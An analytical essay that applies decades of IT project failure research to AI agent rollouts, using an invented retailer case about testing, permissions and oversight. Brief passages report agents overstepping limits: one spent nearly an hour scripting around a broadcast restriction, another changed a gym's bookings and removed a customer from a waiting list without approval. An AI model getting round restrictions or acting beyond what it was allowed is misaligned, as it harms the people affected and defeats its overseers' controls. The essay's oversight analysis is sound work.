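# What IT project failure research predicts about safety shortcuts in AI agent rollouts

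## The prediction and the terms needed to judge it

For about five decades, researchers have studied why software projects run late, why planners expect too much of them, and why managers keep paying for projects that ought to stop. Organisations are now putting *AI agents* into daily use. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, changing records or sending messages. Many agent projects struggle too, and the older research suggests that people trying to rescue a late one will cut its testing, loosen its access rules and weaken its oversight. Board members, auditors, security leads and regulators may have to judge whether this is happening. An invented case makes that judgement easier to discuss.

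An online furniture retailer is building an agent to answer customers, move delivery dates, cancel orders and pay refunds. In January the board approved it for launch at the start of June. It is now early September. In the pilot, the agent settles 45% of conversations without help, compared with the 70% promised in the business case. The chief executive has told customers and investors that the agent will go live on 1 October. The project director has four weeks left, and the unfinished checks would take about nine.

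The *rollout* is this whole effort, from approval through the pilot to daily operation. The director is under *rescue pressure*, meaning pressure to make a project that is already behind or disappointing look successful or go live on time. This is narrower than wanting to move fast. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, but a leader can feel that way on the first day of a project that is on schedule. A survey of over 1,500 senior finance leaders for the tax-software company Avalara comes closer to measuring rescue pressure. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?*, more than 90% of them reported moderate to significant career pressure to show that agents pay off, but some may have been describing rollouts that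 were going well.

### How an agent differs from ordinary software

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a model connected to tools, data sources, memory and planning steps, and meant to run without continuous human intervention. At the retailer, the model reads a complaint, looks up the order, works out whether the refund policy applies and calls the payment system to refund the customer £80, without a programmer having written code for that particular refund.

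An accounting package that computes a refund correctly today will normally do so again tomorrow, but an AI agent may not. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one of which simulates customer service with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. They switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could do a task still often failed to do it every time, and this consistency improved little across two years of model releases, up to mid-2026. The newest models did break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common of the remaining violations in the customer-service tasks.

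Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found much the same on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46% of tasks moved between score bands (pass, partial or fail) over five identical runs. The score on a single task can change greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on a later run.

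Agents also have access to real systems, and they can combine their permitted actions in ways nobody planned. Ordinary software can do harm too, as when a faulty payroll system underpays people, but an engineer can in principle list what that system will do by reading its code. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which its user had not approved and which it could not undo.

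The retailer also rents the model itself, which the provider can change or withdraw. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. Interviewees described agents whose planning and tool use changed after a provider's update, although the team had not changed its own code or instructions. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model and gives an earliest retirement date for each active model. It notified customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, and requests to the model failed from 30 November.

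Suppose the retailer received such a notice in mid-August. Its model would be withdrawn two weeks after launch, and every test since the spring would have been run on a system that customers use so briefly. Suppliers of ordinary software also force upgrades, so this is a difference of degree. But a three-month rollout delay is longer than the entire notice period.

### Testing, permissions discipline and oversight

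*Testing* means checking, before an agent is released or given more to do, whether it works and how it fails. The retailer planned to replay 200 past refund requests, five times each, and compare the results with a pass mark that the head of risk had agreed beforehand. The repetition matters because an agent that gets a certain request right 60% of the time will usually pass a single run, but will pass five in a row only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5 \approx 0.08$). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends both repeated runs and minimum acceptable results fixed before the runs start. Fixing the minimum in advance matters because a team that is running late and has already seen the scores can always set the pass mark just below them.

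*Permissions discipline* means giving an agent only the access its task needs, reviewing that access, and keeping approval steps meaningful. The retailer's agent was to see only the orders of the customer it was talking to, and to pay refunds of up to £100, with a member of staff approving anything larger. The payment system has to enforce the £100 limit, because a sentence in the agent's instructions is much weaker. One practitioner Lyu and colleagues interviewed described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round a restriction on broadcasting messages.

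The staff approval can also become less effective while remaining formally in place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) notes that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. A clerk with 400 refund approvals to clear in a shift is therefore probably not checking many of them. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a similar hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component that nobody reviewed properly and from there reaches billing and refunds.

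*Oversight* means monitoring agents in use, reporting problems upward, and giving someone independent the power to stop the rollout. At the retailer, two employees were to read 100 randomly chosen conversations a week and report errors to the board's audit committee. The head of risk, who does not answer to the project director, could switch off refunds. Oversight is still needed after good testing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance, and thorough testing of long sequences costs more than most organisations can afford. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) similarly describes staff watching the system in real time, intervening, and pausing or stopping it. The definition includes upward reporting and independence because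 a monitor who answers to the director of a late project may see the problem but be unable to act on it.

### Shortcuts and legitimate cuts

The retailer's team has four weeks to do nine weeks of checks, so it proposes to run each of the 200 requests only once. It also wants to give the agent a senior clerk's login, because the restricted account keeps producing errors, and to replace the weekly reading with the supplier's dashboard. Each is a *safety shortcut*, which means dropping, shrinking or bypassing a planned check in testing, permissions or oversight without reducing the risk the check was meant to cover.

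Suppose the team drops refunds from the October launch and removes the agent's access to the payment system. This is a legitimate cut, and the team no longer needs the refund tests because the agent can't pay anyone. Taking "refunds" off the customer's menu but leaving the agent's payment credentials in place would be a shortcut, since a confused or manipulated agent could still use them. An auditor therefore has to check what the agent can still access, which the feature list doesn't show.

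Legitimate cuts are common among agents that work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployments through interviews and surveyed practitioners on 86 deployed systems. It found teams giving up capability in exchange for control. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers and cannot touch the live system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend reducing an agent's autonomy and access when it fails, so a team that shrinks a struggling rollout is following their advice.

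The definition has two weaknesses. It counts dropping a redundant check as a shortcut, even though a team that drops one of two identical reviews does no harm. It also covers only planned checks, so a team that never planned a check has not taken a shortcut, though its agent may be no safer than if the team had planned the check and cut it. In 75% of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, the team had no curated set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring.

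### The prediction as a chain

Spelled out, the prediction has five links:

1. The plan is optimistic, and the rollout falls short of it.
2. The organisation continues the project.
3. The launch date or the budget stays fixed.
4. The team cuts checks to fit.
5. Harm becomes likelier than it would have been with those checks in place.

Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the others hold. Optimism bias, the unintended tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar ones did, would explain the first link. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) reports that many teams expected rapid acceleration and then ran into instability in early deployments. The second link overlaps with escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing course of action despite evidence against it, although continuing is sometimes sensible. The third link no longer holds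 if the retailer's chief executive moves the date.

Most of the prediction's content is in the fourth link, and evidence of shortcuts taken for reasons other than lateness can easily be mistaken for support for it. One of the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that everyone knows the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". This describes a team skipping safeguards for the sake of performance, not because a project is late. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports another reason, drawn from Amazon Web Services' interviews with 154 executives. Some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. The fifth link fails wherever the missing check would not have caught a problem.

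A chain of likely links can still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds in 80% of the cases where all the earlier ones held. Then all five hold in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of rollouts. Someone judging a particular rollout usually knows that some links already hold. Three hold for the retailer: its project is short of its plan, the board has kept it going, and the date is public. On the same made-up numbers, the chance that the other two also hold is $0.8^2$, or 64%.

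The percentages have to be conditional, but published figures often are not. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites a survey of information systems auditors that found some escalation in 30 to 40% of all IT projects. The second link depends on the share among projects that have already fallen short. If half of all projects fall short, and only those can escalate, that share would be 60 to 80%.

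### What kinds of evidence there are

Surveys like that one can reach many organisations and show how common people say something is. But they depend on respondents' memory and candour and on who chose to answer, and they rarely show what caused what. Laboratory experiments can show cause because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues (2023) found that giving a failing information systems project a positive name made people more willing to continue it. However, participants usually have no money or career at stake. Field data, such as budgets, schedules, test logs and access records from real projects, capture what people did under real stakes, but late projects differ from punctual ones in many ways besides lateness. For example, they tend to be harder. Official inquiries can obtain internal emails and question witnesses, so they are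 often the only source that shows who knew what before a launch. But governments order them after disasters, so they provide almost no evidence of how many projects took the same shortcuts without serious consequences.

A non-exhaustive search of preprints and the open web in December 2026 found no study that tests the whole chain on agent rollouts. Several works come close. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI developers and links competitive pressure to more urgent deployment and weaker ethical oversight. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that production pressure leads frontier laboratories to treat safety work as friction. Both concern companies racing each other to build AI, which is a different situation from the retailer's. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) studies escalation of commitment, but in language models themselves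 rather than in the organisations that use them. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey of 260 practitioners for the monitoring company Monte Carlo. That survey concerns readiness at launch rather than lateness, and a team can ship too early even if its project never slipped.

Research on the oversight of AI agents at work has so far looked mostly at settings with little pressure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on 17 developers, 12 of them from a single technology company. Most had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so it is hard to infer from them what happens to oversight when money and time run out.

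To test the prediction directly, researchers would follow a group of rollouts from approval onwards, recording the original date, planned checks and planned access for each. They would later compare the late rollouts with the punctual ones to see which checks were dropped, whether the access those checks covered was dropped too, and what incidents followed. This test needs records from inside organisations, which interviews cannot replace. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could supply some of these records.

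## Estimating how likely a rollout is to fall short

The retailer's board could have estimated the chance of a late or disappointing launch in January, before anything had gone wrong. The project team presumably built its June date from the steps it could see, such as connecting the order system and running a pilot. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this the *inside view*. Taking the *outside view* means setting most of those details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. The inside view tends to produce an error that Kahneman and Tversky had earlier named the *planning fallacy*, in which people expect their own project to go roughly to plan even when they know that most projects like it ran late.

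Kahneman saw this happen in the 1970s, in a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members, including a curriculum expert, gave estimates of the time left that ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years to finish the curriculum.

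Like the prediction with its five links, a plan can be unlikely to hold even when every step looks reasonable. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

The retailer's business case doesn't show whether its team believed the forecast. The team may have sincerely expected the agent to settle 70% of conversations, which would be optimism bias. Or it may have expected 50% and written 70% because the board would have rejected anything lower. That would be *strategic misrepresentation*, which means deliberately understating costs and risks to get a project approved.

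In a 2002 paper on public works subtitled *Error or Lie?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and final costs for 258 transport projects. Costs ended above the estimate far more often than below it, and estimates had not improved over 70 years, although honest forecasters ought to learn from their mistakes. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought random error could not explain this pattern and concluded that planners were lying. They were probably right about random error, but optimism bias also pushes estimates in one direction, and the curriculum expert shows that people can know the record and still not use it.

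Optimism and misrepresentation need different remedies. An optimistic team lacks a good comparison, so showing it the results of similar projects should help. A team that is misrepresenting its project may already know those results, and will pick whichever past projects look best. In that case the board has to give the forecast to someone who gains nothing from approval, and penalise anyone who hides an unfavourable estimate. Penalising late delivery is riskier, because a director who would lose a bonus for missing a June deadline has one more reason to cut safety checks in May. An auditor who wants to tell optimism from misrepresentation can ask for earlier drafts of the business case and for the supplier's own estimate.

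### What happened to past IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind. It uses records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from firms willing to share their data. The records include both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

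The median project cost almost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a small number of projects had enormous overruns. The largest overrun was on a workflow project that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. That project alone raises the sample mean by about 0.06.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a *power law* described the large overruns well. Under a power law, very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Their curve starts at projects that cost more than twice their estimate, of which there were 495. The paper gives these projects' share as 26.5%. The *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget, not of all 4,677. As a share of all projects, the 495 are 10.6%. The same figures imply that only 40% of projects went over budget.

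The fitted exponent is 2.3, and it describes how quickly the curve falls as overruns grow. To get the share of projects above a given cost, one subtracts 1 from it. Among the 495 projects, the share that cost more than $x$ times the estimate is then roughly

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

Each doubling of $x$ multiplies this share by $2^{-1.3}$, or about 0.41. So about 41% of the 495 would cost more than four times their estimate, and about 41% of those more than eight times.

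Such a curve has a finite average only if this second exponent, here 1.3, is greater than 1. To see why, divide the projects into bands: those costing 2 to 4 times the estimate, 4 to 8 times, 8 to 16 times, and so on. Each band has about 0.41 times as many projects as the one before, but they cost twice as much relative to their estimates. Each band therefore adds $2 \times 2^{-1.3} \approx 0.81$ times as much to the average as the previous band. These contributions shrink fast enough to add up to a finite number. If the exponent were 0.8, each band would have $2^{-0.8} \approx 0.57$ times as many projects and would add about 1.15 times as much as the previous band, so the total would grow without limit. In practice, the average of a growing sample would never settle, because sooner or later a project with a large enough overrun would raise it again.

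With an exponent of 1.3, the average is finite. The paper doesn't report an average for the 495 projects, but the fitted curve implies $2 \times 1.3 / 0.3$, or about 8.7 times the estimate. This agrees with the overall mean of 1.8 if the other 89% of projects came in on budget on average. But the figure is sensitive to the exponent, since 1.2 would give 12 times the estimate and 1.4 would give 7.

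Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that the average IT overrun "does not exist", because the exponent drops below 1 (below 2 on the paper's own scale) when they fit the curve only to projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. This claim seems too strong. Whether an average exists depends on the far end of the curve, and the exponent did not stay below 1 at still higher cut-offs, though very few projects remain there. Real sponsors also stop paying at some point, which limits how large an overrun can get. The advice that a board shouldn't plan around an average overrun still holds. The board can instead ask whether the organisation could bear a very bad result. An earlier article, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), suggests testing whether a company could absorb a 400% overrun on its largest technology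 project while getting only 25 to 50% of the benefits.

The sample probably makes IT projects look more successful than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached supplied data, and firms that track their results may run projects better than others. The sample also leaves out all cancelled projects. And a project can stay on budget by dropping features or checks, which a cost comparison would not show.

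*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found similar delays in a smaller dataset of 1,355 public-sector projects with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of projects were outliers, with a median cost overrun of 130%. This share is higher than the 10.6% above largely because the paper counted a project as an outlier if it overran its budget by 25%, whereas the 495 projects had all at least doubled their cost.

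In the 2011 article, one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average. About 1,353 of its 1,471 projects (92%) were public, so the two papers probably describe largely the same projects and shouldn't count as independent sources.

These results are much milder than the best-known statistics on software failure, which come from the Standish Group's Chaos reports. The 1994 report gave an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold reviewed that figure in 2006 and found it far above those of comparable surveys, perhaps because Standish had over-sampled failed projects. The older surveys that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list have mean cost overruns of about 10% to 67%. Eveleens and Verhoef objected in 2010 to Standish's definition of success, which requires a project to meet its original estimates of time, cost and features. An organisation can score well by padding its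 estimates. Budzier and Flyvbjerg, who cite that paper, add that using the Standish definitions can harm an organisation.

IT projects normally finish moderately late, and perhaps one in ten goes far over budget, so "most IT projects fail" is a poor starting point for judging a rollout.

### The failure rates quoted for AI

Three much higher figures circulate for AI projects, and none of them is a count of agent rollouts that fell short.

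Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, predicted that organisations would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The announcement gives no method, and its only survey data come from a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested, not about cancellations. It also directs Gartner's clients to a report on avoiding agentic AI failure, so the company has a commercial interest in readers' concern about failure. A year earlier, Gartner (2024) predicted that organisations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, for nearly the same reasons.

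To score the 40% forecast, someone would have to list the agent projects under way in mid-2025 and count how many had stopped by the end of 2027. Pan and colleagues' sample of deployed systems can't provide this count because it leaves out projects that never reached deployment. Cancellation also differs from falling short, since a company may cancel a sound project after a merger or keep a hopeless one going for years.

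The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA, which works on infrastructure for agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed over 300 public AI initiatives. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Elsewhere, the report describes the 5% as a share of pilots and, in another place, as a share of tools.

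In the report's own figures, 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Wiblin (2026) makes this point in a podcast episode, and adds that the authors were working on the kind of agent technology they recommend. The definition of success was also demanding, because users or executives had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, which Wiblin says had to appear within six months. BigDATAwire also criticises how little the report explains the 95%.

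Wiblin calls a 25% success rate impressive, but the sample is too small to support that figure either. If the percentages come from the 52 interviewed organisations, as Wiblin thinks likely, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. For three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The report also puts the deployment rate at roughly 67% for tools built with outside partners and 33% for tools built in-house. It is hard to see how those rates could average 25% unless "deployment" and "successful implementation" mean different things. Many of the tools were also not agents, and some only summarised calls or sorted documents.

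The third figure is that 80% of AI projects fail, which people often attribute to the research institute RAND. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, RAND was citing other research. RAND itself interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail, and such interviews can't give a failure rate. They did reveal something close to the planning fallacy. Many leaders expected AI projects to take weeks when they needed months or longer, and teams delivered many projects only partly complete.

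An auditor who sees one of these figures in a board paper should probably not treat it as the probability that a rollout will fall short. The causes of the failures are more useful, because someone can check whether they are present in a particular rollout.

### A forecast for the retailer

*Reference class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view, in which the forecaster predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported in 2011 that the method had become mandatory for big public projects in the UK and Denmark. The following example shows how the retailer might have used it in January. All the numbers about past projects are invented.

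The board first chooses a measurable outcome, here the time from approval to launch. The plan allows five months, from the start of January to the start of June. The head of risk then finds ten customer-service automation projects at other companies and divides the actual duration of each by its planned duration. From lowest to highest, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0.

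Three of the ten projects finished on time, so the forecast is a 70% chance of missing June. The median ratio is 1.3, which gives $5 \times 1.3 = 6.5$ months, or mid-July. If the board wants a date with an 80% chance of success, it should use 1.8, the ratio that eight of the ten projects met. That gives nine months, so the date to promise is the start of October.

All ten of those projects finished. Suppose the head of risk learns of two more that were cancelled. Now only three of twelve were on time, and the board has to use a ratio of 3.0 to cover 80% of the class. The safe date moves from October to the following April. Cancelled projects are easy to leave out by mistake because they often have no final records.

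The choice of class matters just as much. The table compares three classes, counting finished projects only.

| Invented reference class | Projects | On time | Median launch | 80% launched by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own past IT projects | 10 | 50% | Early June | Start of July |
| Customer-service automation elsewhere | 10 | 30% | Mid-July | Start of October |
| Agents that can pay refunds | 5 | 20% | Start of October | Start of January |

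A project director who wanted approval would choose the top row and could defend the choice because it covers the same company and staff. The bottom row matches the technology best but has only five projects. If one more had finished on time, the on-time share would have doubled to 40%. No formula determines which row to use, but the head of risk can at least name the classes before looking up the results, and show the board all three. If even the most favorable class gives only a 50% chance of a June launch, the board knows not to announce that date to investors.

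Real data also leave it unclear how narrow a class should be. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 41% of data-management projects became outliers, compared with 14% of infrastructure projects. But in the larger 2022 sample, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between project types in the pattern of large overruns. Some differences between narrow classes may therefore be noise, and a forecaster with few close matches might do better with a broader class.

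Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that projects whose own people described them as unique were three times as likely to become outliers. Novel projects may be harder, or people who think their project is unique may not look for comparisons. Either way, the common objection that nothing like a team's project has ever existed is a reason for a more cautious forecast.

The board can apply the method to benefits too. If similar projects typically delivered three quarters of the automation they promised, the retailer should have expected the agent to automate about 52% of conversations, not 70%, and checked whether it would still pay for itself at that level.

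Someone who joins in September needs a different calculation because the project has already been running for eight months. Seven of the ten past projects had launched by that point, so they are no longer a fair comparison. The other three took 9, 11 and 15 months, so only one of them would have been ready by 1 October. The team's own estimate of nine more weeks, which would mean launching in early November, is another inside view.

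### Whether better models make the past irrelevant

The strongest argument against estimating from past AI projects is that the technology has changed so much. Wiblin points out that the pilots in the MIT report ran on 2024 models, which were far weaker than later ones. When Gartner made its forecast in June 2025, its analyst blamed the immaturity of "current models", which companies have since replaced. If a project failed because its model couldn't follow a refund policy, its failure is weak evidence about a rollout whose model can follow one.

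But many of the recorded causes have little to do with the model. RAND's interviewees described teams that misunderstood the business problem, lacked suitable data or had no infrastructure to deploy the system. In the MIT report, the most common barrier was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. A better model may help with some of this, such as by handling messier data, but it won't make a finance department willing to give up control of refunds.

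There is also some evidence that overruns can persist while technology improves. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of cost overruns between 2002 and 2014, although smartphones and cloud computing transformed IT in that period. This may be because planners promise more when their tools get better. A shortfall is measured against a plan, so a team that expects 90% automation from a stronger model can miss by as much as a team that expected 70% from a weaker one. The comparison is imperfect because AI models have probably improved faster than most of the technology in that sample.

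Connections between systems may matter more than the model. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise when a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components and got a similar power law. This is weak evidence, because they allowed the first faulty component to overrun by up to 280 times its planned cost and did not test the mechanism on real projects. Still, the retailer's agent depends on the order, payment and staff login systems, and replacing the model would not remove those connections.

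A sensible forecaster would therefore estimate the share of conversations the agent can settle separately from the setup time. Recent tests of the current model are better evidence for the share than a chatbot project from 2023. Older IT projects are probably still a good reference class for the time needed to connect the payment system, agree the refund rules and train the staff. If the retailer switches to a stronger model in September to raise the share above 45%, it will need a new forecast of that share and will have to repeat the tests it ran on the old model.

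## Telling stubborn continuation from reasonable persistence

By early September the retailer's agent is three months late and resolves 45% of conversations instead of 70%, but the board is still paying for it. This could be sensible, because many useful systems were late and disappointing for a while. It could also be escalation of commitment, if the evidence already shows that the project should stop or change direction.

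Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) give a fairly clear example in *Why Software Projects Escalate*. In 1992 California's Department of Social Services began a child support system under a $75.5 million contract, due for completion in September 1995. Cost overruns and political struggles soon followed, but the state carried on until November 1997, when its chief information officer cancelled the project after $100 million of direct spending.

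The evidence is usually less one-sided while a project is still running. Pan, Pan and Newman (2009), in *Managing Information Technology Project Escalation and De-Escalation*, call an event ambiguous when the project group neither accepts nor rejects the state of the work. They argue that these events give interested outsiders, such as senior managers, the most room to intervene. The retailer's pilot result is ambiguous. Supporters can point out that the agent already handles nearly half of all conversations, and critics that it misses its target by 25 percentage points.

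### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

In 1976, Barry Staw published the experiment that started this field. Business students played an executive at an invented company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, while the rest read that someone else had made that choice. All of them read how the divisions did over the next five years, then split another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw also varied whether the chosen division had done well or badly. Anyone who cares only about future returns should ignore who made the first choice.

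*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that participants in Staw's study who had made the first choice put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division if it had done badly, but 46.0% (about $9 million) if it had done well. This tendency was weaker among people who had not made the first choice.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. In 1985 Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which his effect was strongest, and their 96 participants put only 46% of the funds into the failing division. Armstrong and colleagues then ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using Staw's case but replacing research with advertising or product design. On average, participants reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

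The change of business setting might explain that failure, but Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), also found no escalation using Staw's own scenario, translated into Polish. Their 365 participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the responsible participants to write down their reasons. That step might strengthen commitment, but Armstrong and colleagues kept it and still found no effect.

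Later attempts to replicate Staw's 1976 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw's findings. Personal responsibility probably has a smaller or less reliable effect than the 1976 experiment suggested.

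Escalation research extends beyond this one experiment. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) used meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, to examine the many causes researchers had proposed over more than 35 years and to compare the main theories. In an article for the University of Delaware, Sleesman describes a later review in which one factor, positivity, appeared consistently across settings ranging from government programmes to Everest expeditions. This fits Benschop and colleagues' finding about positive project names.

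Armstrong and colleagues also object that, even in the successful experiments, participants had too little information to know which division would earn more from the new money. Someone might reasonably think that a struggling division needed the money more, or want to spread the risk. In the largest of their own experiments, 61% of participants said they would have liked more information. Experiments of this kind can show that people treat a losing project differently, but not that doing so is a mistake.

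### Four explanations and how each one works

*Self-justification* is Staw's own explanation. People who chose a project want to believe, and to convince others, that they chose well. Stopping would mean admitting a mistake, so they spend more, hoping to prove themselves right. At the retailer, this pressure is probably strongest on the chief executive, who announced the launch date to investors.

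*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, explains escalation by how people compare losses. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but to accept it when every option looks like a loss. Suppose the retailer has spent £1.5 million. Finishing the agent would cost another £0.5 million and have a 20% chance of producing £2 million in savings, and otherwise the agent would be worth nothing. A director who still counts the £1.5 million sees two bad options:

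- Stop, and lose £1.5 million for certain.
- Continue, with a 20% chance of breaking even and an 80% chance of losing £2 million. The average loss is £1.6 million.

Continuing is worse on average, but it is the only option that might avoid a loss. A new director who regards the £1.5 million as gone would see the same choice as a £0.5 million bet with an expected return of £0.4 million, and would probably decline it. Money that nobody can recover is a *sunk cost*, and letting it influence the decision is the *sunk cost effect*. *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (Keil, Mixon and colleagues, 1994) found in experiments across several cultures that a high sunk cost may lead people to escalate IT projects.

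Prospect theory and self-justification predict different effects of replacing the person in charge. Self-justification should weaken if the successor had no responsibility for the original choice. The sense of loss that prospect theory describes could remain, because the successor may still see the £1.5 million as a loss to recover.

*Agency theory*, an economic account of delegation, can explain why a manager continues a failing project without assuming any error of reasoning. The manager knows things that the board doesn't and may have different interests. If cancellation would damage the manager's career, continuing can be best for the manager but bad for the company. In a 1993 experiment by Harrison and Harrell, described by Keil and colleagues, participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they believed that they had private information about its prospects and that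 stopping would hurt their reputation. Staff who withhold bad news (the *mum effect*) widen this information gap, and superiors can also discount bad news that reaches them (the *deaf effect*).

The *completion effect* is the urge to finish a project, which grows as the end seems nearer. It is easy to confuse with the sunk cost effect, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually also close to its planned end. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, points out that what looks like a response to past spending may be a response to being close to the end. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which effect is stronger. Conlon and Garland found that completion mattered more, while a 1995 study by Keil, Truex and Mixon suggested that sunk cost did.

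Software projects may be especially prone to the completion effect because they can look almost finished for a long time. In the "90% complete" pattern, programmers' estimates of finished work rise steadily to about 90% and then hardly move. Keil and colleagues cite Fred Brooks's observation that some projects are reported as 90% complete for half their duration, so the board of a 20-month project could hear for ten months that it is nearly finished.

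The same could easily happen with an agent. It may handle common requests well in its first month, which makes a convincing demonstration, while most of the remaining work lies in rare cases, such as refunding an order that a customer paid for with two cards.

Variable results could also encourage stubborn continuation. The dissertation *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes a stock investment experiment in which only people who had first seen an irregular sequence of losses and returns kept investing through a later run of unbroken losses. An agent that succeeds in one demonstration and fails in the next could have a similar effect on its team, though this is only a guess. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking for averages over repeated runs instead of a live demonstration.

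### What auditors reported about real projects

The 30 to 40% escalation rate that the MIT Sloan article cites comes from Keil and colleagues' survey. They wrote to 2,231 members of a US association of information systems auditors and received 579 replies (26%). A random 70% of the sample were asked about a troubled project that kept receiving resources although the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The other 30% were asked the same questions about a completed project that had gone smoothly enough that the auditor never thought it should be stopped or redirected.

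Keil and colleagues estimated how common escalation was from the answers of the 361 surveyed auditors who had at least three years' experience and had seen at least five projects. These auditors said that 38% of their last five projects had escalated, as had 30% of all the projects in their careers. They guessed that 38% of IS projects in general escalated. Escalation lasted 21 months on average, from when it began until someone stopped or redirected the project. Half of the cases lasted 15 months or more.

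| Outcome | Escalated projects | Comparison projects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and successful | 23% | 84% |
| Abandoned before completion | 18% | 4% |
| Over budget | 82% | 48% |
| Average budget overrun | 156% | 18% |
| Late | 91% | 58% |
| Average schedule overrun | 133% | 22% |

The average overruns describe the projects that overran, not all projects in each group.

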